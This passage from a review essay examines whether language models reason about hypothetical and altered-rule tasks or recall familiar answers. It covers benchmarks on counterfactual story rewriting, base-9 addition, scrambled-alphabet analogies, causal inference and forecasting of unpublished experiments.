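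GPT-3 did worse than the small gap between 0.81 and 0.88 suggests. The theory predicts which of two spoiled details should matter more in six comparisons. GPT-3 agreed with four of these predictions, or three when it used the scale, and guessing would get three on average. GPT-3 also gave nearly the same pattern of answers to all three questions, with correlations of at least 0.93. People distinguished between the questions, since a mop that John holds upside down is still a mop although it won't wipe up the water. Their answers about the name correlated only about 0.6 with their answers to the other two questions, and GPT-4's correlations were similar. GPT-3 seems to have judged whether something was wrong with the scenario, with little regard for which question it was asked.

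GPT-3 answered 13 of 15 direct questions about the three objects correctly. It answered that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work, but it didn't use that fact consistently when a story put plastic bags on the end of the stick.

In one scenario, John's mistake is to whisper his dog's name into a whistle. GPT-3 answered that the dog would probably come, which counted as an error, although a dog might well come when its owner whispers its name. When Musker and Pavlick replaced the name with a random word, GPT-3 said that the dog would not come, so in this case it had responded to what John whispered. They also warn against taking GPT-4's success as evidence that it thinks about objects as people do. They argue that if a model trained on text can pass the test, the test may not show what psychologists thought it showed about people either. The scenarios also cover only three objects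 and had been in print for almost two decades.

### Music and the weather

In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues returned to rewriting stories, using models that were current in April 2026. They wanted to test whether a model makes a change and follows its effects, as in Pearl's three-step procedure, or only produces a story that usually goes with the change. Their example is the shooting of President Kennedy. If Oswald *had not* shot him, Kennedy would have lived, assuming Oswald acted alone. But if Oswald *did not* shoot him, somebody else did, because Kennedy died.

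In one story, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. The model has to rewrite the story as if he had listened to classical music. Music doesn't affect clouds, so the comet should stay hidden, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sky was clear and he had a brilliant view. Like the ice-cream seller who hands out shorts to sell more ice cream, the model treated a correlation as a cause. In this case, the story itself supplied the misleading association.

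Raghavan and colleagues wrote 2,377 such scenarios, each with a list of what should change and what should stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the rewrites, and three human experts largely agreed with its verdicts. GPT-5.4 Pro got 55.7% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 itself 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a far smaller open model, got 48.5%. The main results include no score for people. The most common error was altering something the change could not have affected, such as the clouds.

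These scores are low partly because a rewrite counts only if it meets every criterion. If a scenario has three criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all three only 55% of the time.

Some scenarios can also be read in another way. In one, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. The model must rewrite the case to show what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. In the expected answer, the leg is still broken and the baffled staff complain to the medical board. Claude instead rewrote the scan to show an intact bone and inflamed tissue, so that physiotherapy made sense. By Pearl's procedure this is wrong, because changing the surgeon's decision doesn't change whether the bone was broken. But someone asked "what if he had recommended physiotherapy?" might well imagine a case in which a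 competent surgeon would have done so. The music scenario is better evidence, because it's hard to see a sensible reading in which the clouds disappear.

### Open questions and a score of 64.62%

The tests so far have answers that a judge can check against the premise. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions that have no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They took the questions from sites that specialise in hypothetical questions, including *xkcd What If* and AlternateHistory. Just over half are about science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society.

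A model answers in ordinary prose, and GPT-5.4 then scores the answer on two measures. For the first, it splits the answer into separate claims and links two claims wherever the answer presents one as the cause or condition of the other. It then judges whether the answer states each link explicitly. The score is the percentage of links stated explicitly, so an answer with eight explicit links out of twelve gets 67%.

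This measures how clearly an answer spells out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true. An answer that said the seas would freeze without the Moon because moonlight keeps them warm would pass on that link. An answer that left out an obvious step could fail. Drawing the arrows also introduces errors. People who audited the arrows found between 89% and 92% of them valid, so even an answer that spelled out everything might lose several points.

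For the second measure, GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 against several criteria written for that question. This measure does take truth into account, since GPT-5.4 is told to cap the score of an answer with a major factual error. It is also told to choose the lower mark when in doubt and not to treat a merely plausible answer as strong. The lowest mark is 1, so the scale starts at 10%. Answers that only restated the question scored 10.04% on this measure and 2.05% on the first.

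The final score is the average of the two measures.

| Model | Links stated in the answer | Question's own criteria | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The judge, GPT-5.4, might have favoured GPT-5.5 because both come from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues checked this by having Claude Sonnet 5 mark everything again. The models' ranking stayed the same, and their final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. People who marked a sample also agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4, with correlations of 0.81 on the first measure and 0.88 on the second, compared with about 0.92 between the people.

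Nobody had people answer the questions, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% doesn't show that it reasons worse than people do about imaginary situations. A historian or an engineer who wrote a few paragraphs in reply would also leave steps unstated and miss some criteria, and might score 50 or 90. Nor does the score mean that 35% of what GPT-5.5 wrote was wrong. It does allow comparisons between models, and four small ones scored between 41 and 44. On IfQA, an older test whose questions contain a false premise but have short, definite answers, the same six large models all scored between 89% and 93%.

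In Wang and colleagues' worked example, a model was asked what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. It answered that the Allies would still have won in much the same way, but that the debate about women in the armed forces would have moved forward by decades. It gave reasons, such as the difficulty of denying benefits to veterans with combat records. The answer scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, or 50%. Its lowest mark was for not explaining what earlier change would have led the United States to allow women into combat. The model hadn't seen the criteria and had been told only to answer carefully and directly.

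This rule is almost the opposite of the one in CoBe, where Claude lost the point for inventing a reason why the surgeon would have recommended physiotherapy. Here, the answer lost marks for not inventing a reason why the air force would have accepted women. Both rules are defensible, since Pearl's procedure holds the past fixed while historians usually want to know how the change could have come about. But a model can't follow both unless each question makes clear which one applies.

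### Where the answers go wrong

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors in answers that scored below 60 into five types, based on the judge's marks and comments. An answer could have more than one. The percentages in the table are shares of each model's answers that scored below 60. The examples are invented to show what each error might look like in an answer about a world without smartphones.

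| Label | Example | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise drift | People in 2020 pay for coffee with an app on their phone | 14.5% | 38.6% |
| Causal gap | Taxi firms stay rich, with no mention of ride-hailing apps | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| Topology fragmentation | Separate remarks about cameras, maps and dating that never connect | 42.0% | 48.7% |
| Mechanism missing | "Social life would be very different", without saying how | 18.8% | 48.1% |
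| Rubric misalignment | Nothing about the devices people would have used instead, when the criteria require it | 15.9% | 46.8% |

Only premise drift clearly shows a model falling back on the familiar world. A causal gap may be a real hole in the reasoning or a step omitted as too obvious to mention. The percentages are consistent with 69 weak answers (those scoring below 60) from GPT-5.5 and 158 from GLM-5.1. If those counts are right, the judge found premise drift in 10 of GPT-5.5's 220 answers and 61 of GLM-5.1's, not counting any drift in stronger answers. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have kept to the premise in most of its answers and lost most of its marks for not fully explaining what followed.

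## Are correct answers recalled or worked out?

A model can keep to the premise of a question and still be repeating an answer from its training text. To check for this, testers take a task that the model does well and change one of its rules, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong but the method of finding the right one stays the same. A model that works out its answers should do about as well under the new rule, while the score of a model that recalls them should fall sharply.

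In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on altered versions of eleven tasks, which they call counterfactual tasks. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that these are really interventions, since nothing in them is hidden.

### Adding in base 9

One of the tasks is adding two-digit numbers. In base 10 the second column from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, the digits run from 0 to 8, and one carries on reaching nine. Take 27 + 62, an example from Vashishtha and colleagues:

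Base 10: 7 + 2 = 9, so write 9. Then 2 + 6 = 8, so write 8. The answer is 89.

In base 9, 27 + 62 equals 100. The right-hand digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The left-hand digits, 2 and 6, plus the carried 1 also add up to nine, which gives another 0 and a carry of 1.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The number written 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9 and so is written 100. Anyone who can add in columns only needs to carry at 9 instead of 10. A model that has learned "27 + 62 = 89" as a fact would write 89, which isn't a number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

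Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 sums in each of five bases. In the unfamiliar bases, they used only sums whose answers differ from their base-10 answers. They also checked whether the model understood the rule by asking which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Base | Sums, plain prompt | Sums, told to think step by step | Next number |
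|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

Misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on base-9 sums. If each sum took two steps as hard as naming the next number, and GPT-4 got each step right 90% of the time, it would get about 81% of the sums right.

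The difficulty of the arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern either, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the training text must contain far more examples of them.

But GPT-4 had learned more than a list of answers. A large model could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83.4% of those sums right in base 10. In base 9 it got 14.6% right. It seems to have learned a way of adding that was specific to base 10.

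GPT-4 could also adapt when shown worked examples. With 16 in the prompt, its score on two-digit sums in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this was still below the base-10 score of 99.9%, but it is just as notable that the examples closed most of the gap without any further training.

### The same test on other tasks

GPT-4's losses on the other tasks ranged from a few points to nearly ninety. The table gives some of its scores when it was told to think step by step.

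| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | The words come in an order that English doesn't use | 76.0% | 66% to 70% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Name a given note of a famous tune | The tune is in a different key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Complete a trio of cards in the game SET | The numbers on the cards must be neither all the same nor all different | 100.0% | 61.0% |
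| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Predict what a Python program returns | Lists count from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | The compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the chess question, so GPT-4 did little better than chance once the pieces moved. On the room question, guessing would score about 17%, and GPT-4 did worse, presumably because it kept going back to the usual directions. Yet it had passed the checks on both tasks perfectly, naming the squares where the knights and bishops now stood and giving the new coordinates for north and south.

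Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. The study also did not include human participants, and most adults would make mistakes in base-9 arithmetic if they had to answer quickly. Wu and colleagues think people could do these tasks given enough time. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle how much time a fair test should give a model.

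### Reasoning models and changed rules

Reasoning models have that time, because they write out long working before they answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows some of this working for 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the two numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts that back to 146. It also adds the columns directly in base 7, again getting 146. One example doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but it seems clear from the working that the model calculated this answer rather than recalling it.

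Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce this flexibility in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports results for two models trained this way. Under rules that contradicted what they had learned, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. Even Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models tested, gave the ordinary arithmetic answer more often than chance could explain.

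Models also make mistakes under the usual rules. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on adding two numbers in base 10 and writing only the answer, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models were already making errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. A low score under a changed rule may therefore reflect the difficulty of doing a long calculation without written steps, as well as a habit the model can't drop.

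### An alphabet in the wrong order

Researchers have disputed whether GPT-3 recalls or works out its answers to letter puzzles. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved many kinds of analogy as well as university students or better. In one kind, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must say what i j k l becomes. Most people say i j k m. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet, so they printed a scrambled alphabet above each puzzle, such as one beginning x y l k w b f z t n.

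If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? In this alphabet n follows t and s follows c, so the answer is p d i s.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string analogy puzzles to about 260 people and three models. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, an alphabet with 2 to 20 letters out of place, or symbols instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On the hardest puzzles, which combined several complications, people scored only 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

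Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-4's trouble was with counting. They argued that a solver must find each letter's position in the scrambled alphabet, which language models are known to do badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code without telling it what the code was for, and it mostly used the code to look up positions. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Judging by the errors they list, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles whose rule involved neighbouring letters, and 30 of 60 whose rule skipped a letter. The results were nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet invented for the test, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised the puzzles.

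Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzle doesn't require counting. The solver needs to know that s comes after c in the altered alphabet, but not that c is the 24th letter. GPT-4 had been right every time they asked it for the next letter in their altered alphabets. Their reply is strong for rules about neighbouring letters but weaker for rules that skip a letter.

Another of their tests asks the solver to fill in the missing digit in a grid. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. Trouble with counting letters can't explain GPT-4's drop, because this test doesn't use letters.

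The comparison by Webb and colleagues also changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. In the test without code, the researchers asked GPT-4 for only the answer. In the test with code, it could reason at length in writing, and they had it try again when it would not commit to an answer. The written reasoning may have helped as much as the code did.

Their argument that some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable is stronger. For example, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters fits equally well. For h r q a j, the first rule gives j r q a h and the second gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid rule of this sort, as did 39% of people's errors, according to the Lewis and Mitchell figures they cite.

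In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi tested newer models on the same kinds of puzzle, with 600 puzzles in each column (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
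| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the puzzles that skip a letter. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so they can't say how much scrambling it lowered each model's score. GPT-5.4 can have lost at most about three points, since its score on the ordinary alphabet couldn't exceed 100%. The only scrambled alphabet they used had been public since 2023, so the models may have been helped a little by seeing it in training. Long and colleagues also don't say whether the models could run code, so the result doesn't settle the argument about counting. But not every language model still has the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found in GPT-4.

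### Causal questions and memorised tests

In one test in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and three colleagues had GPT-4 decide which of two things causes the other, for example altitude or temperature. It got 97% right, 13 points more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods had only measurements of the two things, whereas GPT-4 had only their names. Zečević and colleagues would point out that a model that knows the names can recite what people have written about them.

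Kıcıman and his colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the test. They gave it the beginnings of rows from the published table describing the pairs and asked it to fill in the rest. It filled in about 61% of the missing entries correctly and completed about a quarter of the rows without a mistake, so the table was evidently in its training text.

GPT-4 may not have recalled its answers from the table, because it could have learned from any geography book that altitude affects temperature. Either way, the 97% result doesn't show whether it could judge the direction of causation between two things nobody had written about. For a different task, deciding whether an event in a short story was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, the researchers wrote new stories set in a chemistry laboratory. GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published stories (about 86%). This is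 better evidence that it worked out its answers, although there were only a few new stories.

Stating all the causes in the question is a stricter way to rule out recall. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, does this in about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes what causes what, gives some probabilities, and asks for an answer that a program has already worked out using Pearl's rules. Some questions use everyday names, some use names that make the causes contradict common sense, and some use invented words. Replacing shorts and ice cream with two nonsense words would turn the ice-cream seller's problem into such a question.

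GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would get about half. A prompt that led it through the steps, such as drawing the causal graph and choosing a formula, raised this to 70%. Its scores for everyday, perverse and invented names were within three points of one another, so familiar content gave it almost no advantage, unlike in the tests by Wu and colleagues. But GPT-4 scored so close to chance that unfamiliar names could not have lowered its score much.

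In 2024, Tejas Kasetty and colleagues tested the narrower skill of identifying which links in a stated causal graph survive an intervention. For example, if a seller gives everybody shorts, the weather no longer affects who wears them but still affects who buys ice cream. They found the GPT models' accuracy promising.

*CounterBench* (2025) poses harder questions about stated causes, again with nonsense names, and most models initially did about as well as guessing. The researchers then wrote a prompt that made the models work step by step and backtrack when a line of reasoning failed. With it, GPT-4o got every basic question right and averaged 89.8% across all question types. GPT-4o could therefore do most of the reasoning when a prompt laid out how to proceed, much as GPT-4 could add in base 9 after seeing some examples.

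### Finding a hidden value

Vashishtha and colleagues make the same objection to *CounterBench*. To measure how much difference it makes to have to infer a hidden value, the first of Pearl's three steps, they wrote their own problems in pairs. One version hides a value and the other states it. Here is the hidden version of one of their word problems, slightly shortened:

Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, plus a service fee for each tray. A 14% discount applies to the price of the trays but not to the fee. The total for 6 trays is $353.88. What would it have been for 11?

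The intended solution starts by finding the fee:

6 × 68 × 0.86 = 350.88, which leaves 353.88 − 350.88 = 3.00, or $0.50 a tray

11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = 643.28 + 5.50 = $648.78

The other version states the $0.50 fee, so the solver can skip to the second line. On problems like these, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when the problem stated the hidden value and 68.6% when it didn't. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%.

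However, this problem has a shortcut. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so one can divide $353.88 by 6 and multiply by 11 to get $648.78 without finding the fee. The shortcut would fail if the $3 were a flat delivery charge, because the total for 11 trays would then be $646.28. Some of the other problems do have flat charges. Since only some of the word problems require the models to infer something, the drop may understate how much trouble they have with those that do.

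The computer programs, such as the earlier one with the hidden number r, are a cleaner test. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Programs with "while" loops | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
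| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when they knew the hidden values, but got less than half right when they didn't. Their figures show scores below half only for the programs with three hidden values. On the other programs, the two models got between 55% and 90% right without the hidden values, which is still a clear drop from nearly perfect.

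The marking is also strict, because several hidden values may fit the observed output and lead to different answers, and a model gets credit only if it lists all of them. When partly complete lists also get credit, o4-mini's score on the programs with three hidden values rises from 42.3% to 51.9%.

The models' written working shows some of what went wrong. In one case, a model skipped the first step entirely, deciding that the problem was too complex and assuming that the hidden number was 3. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every possible value in turn as a failure. This seems harsh, since it is a slow but valid way to find a hidden number when the range is small.

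### Where the methods come from

If models work out some answers by a method, they must have learned the method somewhere. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for its source in the training data of two models from the company Cohere. They estimated how much each of five million documents from that data had raised or lowered the probability of a model's answer to a given question. Some questions asked for facts and others for simple mathematics, such as the slope of a line through two points.

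For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. This was so for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics, the answer was almost never there. Instead, the same documents tended to be influential for many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to do the calculation, with a formula or a piece of code. The slope of the line through (2, 3) and (5, 9), for example, is

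(9 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2) = 2

A document that gives the formula helps with every pair of points, while one that only mentions the answer 2 helps with hardly any. The five million documents searched are a small part of the training data, so the answers to the mathematical questions may have been elsewhere. But the answers to the factual questions turned up often, even though that search had the same limit.

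This fits the view that models pass on what people have written, if that includes methods as well as facts. It may also explain why GPT-4 struggled so much with addition in base 9. Nearly every document that shows how to add uses base 10, so a model that learns the method from them may learn "carry at ten" as part of it.

Training can make a model's method more general. Vashishtha and colleagues trained some small Qwen models on short programs to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, and trained others on the same kind of program by rewarding them whenever their own answer was right. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, imitation raised the score on similar programs from 13.9% to 59.0%, and reward raised it to 67.8%. On programs with "while" loops, which neither model had seen in training, imitation lowered the score slightly, from 3.3% to 2.1%, and reward raised it to only 8.1%.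 But the rewarded models, unlike the imitators, also improved on word problems like Ravi's, although they had trained only on programs.

Stating a rule is different from applying it, and models may state rules largely by recall. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and correctly judged that it didn't.

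Mancoridis and her colleagues report a failure rate of 55% when models decide whether something is an example of a concept they have just defined. They scale the rate so that 100% means guessing, so 55% on a yes-or-no question corresponds to about 72% correct answers. That is much worse than one would expect of a person who had just given a perfect definition. An examiner can usually infer that a student who defines a concept can also apply it, but that inference is unsafe with these models, as it was with GPT-4's knowledge of where the knights stood.

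### Measuring how much carries over

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and the evidence since then supports them. A simple way to put a model on that continuum is to ask what share of its ability survives the change of rule:

share = (score under the changed rule − chance) ÷ (score under the usual rule − chance)

For GPT-4, told to think step by step, this gives

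Chess with knights and bishops swapped: (53.6 − 50) ÷ (87.8 − 50) ≈ 0.10

Adding in base 9: 38.6 ÷ 98.2 ≈ 0.39

Adding in base 9 after 16 examples: 88.4 ÷ 99.9 ≈ 0.88

For GPT-5.4 on the scrambled alphabet, the share is at least 0.97. The share depends on the model, the task and the prompt, and the same model can be near either end of the scale. A tester who reports only one result could make GPT-4 appear either to repeat memorized answers or to work them out fairly well.

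It would be more informative to change the task in steps and plot the share of correct answers. Tests in different number bases already do this roughly, but bases differ in how hard their sums are as well as in how common they are. Changing the script avoids this problem, since 27 + 62 is the same sum in any numerals. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models do arithmetic better in the scripts and formats that are common in their training data. The difficulty of the sum can hardly explain such a difference, although a model may also read rare numerals less reliably.

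Researchers can also look inside a model for the method it uses. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a disagreement about how models add. Some researchers have found something like an algorithm, for example a network that places numbers around a circle and adds by rotating, like the hand of a clock. Others have found a collection of rules of thumb. One such rule, which the work on scripts mentions, is to look only one digit ahead for a carry. A model that writes the answer to 445 + 355 from left to right must choose the first digit before adding the rest. The middle digits add to 9, which doesn't carry. But the last digits add to 10, which raises the 9 to 10, so the answer begins with 8 and not 7. A model that used this rule would get most sums right, but a tester could predict that it would fail on this one.

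When a model writes out its working, researchers can check each step separately. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) replaces common inputs with rare ones, such as longer numbers or sums in base 2, and looks for signs of memorisation in each token of the working. A model may work out most of a problem and still use one remembered sum that is false under the changed rules.

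A good test would combine these checks. The testers would invent the changed rules after the model's training ended, confirm that the model could state them, and vary how far the rules departed from the familiar ones. They would also give people the same puzzles, with as much time to write out their working as the model had. None of the studies above did all of this. Lewis and Mitchell came closest, but they didn't have the models write out their working.

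## Can models predict the results of experiments nobody has published?

A model can't recall the result of an experiment run after its training ended, whereas a person could work out the answer to a letter puzzle before any model sees it. Experiments are therefore the nearest thing to a fair test of Elton's claim that predicting something new requires an explanatory theory. In each one, researchers ask what a particular change would do, as Elton did about bleach, trade and hot sauce, and then measure the answer.

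A model may predict a result correctly because it has something like a theory of why the change has its effect, or because the experiment is so similar to earlier ones that their results carry over. So a tester needs to know how new each experiment was as well as how often the model was right.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

Some tests are not designed to rule out recall. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose the outcomes of field experiments in economics and other social sciences. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, it was right about 78% of the time on 319 experiments. All of them had already been published, so GPT-4 may have recalled some of the results.

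Testing only on papers that came out after a model's training cut-off is better, but researchers often give talks or post drafts long before they publish. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took unusual care over this. Economists often register a public description of a trial before they run it. Vivalt gave these descriptions to six models, asked them how large the effects would be, and compared their forecasts with results that first appeared in 2026. Several safeguards kept the results from the models:

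- Each model forecast only papers released after its own cut-off. GPT-6 Astra, with a cut-off of 30 April 2026, got only papers from May onwards.
- Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, companion papers, CVs and the press, and dropped the whole paper if any of its results had come out early.
- The models had no web access and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers that remained, but they did report some for papers that Vivalt had dropped, so this check could detect recall.
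- Whoever wrote the forecasting questions (in this case, other AI models) worked from the registered plans and never saw the results.

Vivalt also reasoned that a model would forecast a leaked paper suspiciously well, and so removed the best-forecast papers, up to about half of the total. The forecasts for the rest still beat a simple average of the effects in other papers. These checks don't fully rule out leakage, because researchers who had seen early results might have revised their plans to match.

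*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collects laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each outcome until the model has made its prediction. Testers therefore don't need to rely on what companies report about their training data.

### GPT-4 as a sample of Americans

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of the text. The 70 experiments measured 476 effects in nationally representative samples totaling 105,165 Americans.

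The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would after reading each text, and calculated the effects from its answers in the same way. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat the human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have read, so recall can't explain that result. Older models, including GPT-3, did worse.

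GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be too large. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true effect. A campaign could use such a model to choose its best message, but would overestimate how much support the message would gain.

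*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, revises the counts to 469 effects and 119,330 participants and describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. It also expands the test on megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, from nine studies with 346 effects in the 2024 paper to 15 with 606 effects. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower for megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. They may be lower partly because a megastudy's treatments usually share one aim, whereas across 70 unrelated experiments a forecaster can do well just by knowing which topics people rarely change their minds about.

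*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and how people judge each other. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3. This suggests that models had only recently gained this ability, since GPT-3.5 could barely predict these results and the next model matched the experts.

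The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* article, warned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding them. But Elton claimed that one can't predict the unseen without a theory, so GPT-4's success counts against his claim unless these experiments were unseen only in a weak sense. They may have been, because although the texts were new, social scientists have run many experiments in which people read a short message and then give an opinion.

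Studies that move away from this format have had worse results. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared models fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from past experiments with two field experiments that tried to get people vaccinated. The models did not reproduce how the interventions changed behaviour. Adding their simulated participants to the real data improved the precision of the estimates no more than a regression on four survey items did. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) covered 11 interventions in 62 countries and found that simulated participants could give realistic survey answers but still respond wrongly to the interventions.

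*Synthetic Participants* reports that models fine-tuned on experiments get much of their accuracy from predicting results within families of closely related studies. But *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that training on 210 past experiments also improved predictions for studies entirely new to the model.

### Choosing between a real abstract and an altered one

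Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether base and instruction-tuned models could tell real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. Their test, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote an altered version of each by changing the results, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They kept the background and methods the same and made sure the abstract was still coherent.

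Nobody asked the models a question. Luo and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity for both versions, which is *e* raised to the average training penalty per token, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. If the average penalty is 2.00 for the real abstract and 2.02 for the altered one, the perplexities are

e^2.00 ≈ 7.39 and e^2.02 ≈ 7.54

and the model has chosen correctly.

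The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an abstract's topic reached 66.2%. Base models did about three points better than their conversation-tuned versions, and models with 7 billion parameters did as well as much larger ones. So training on text alone, without human ratings or reinforcement learning, was enough to beat the experts.

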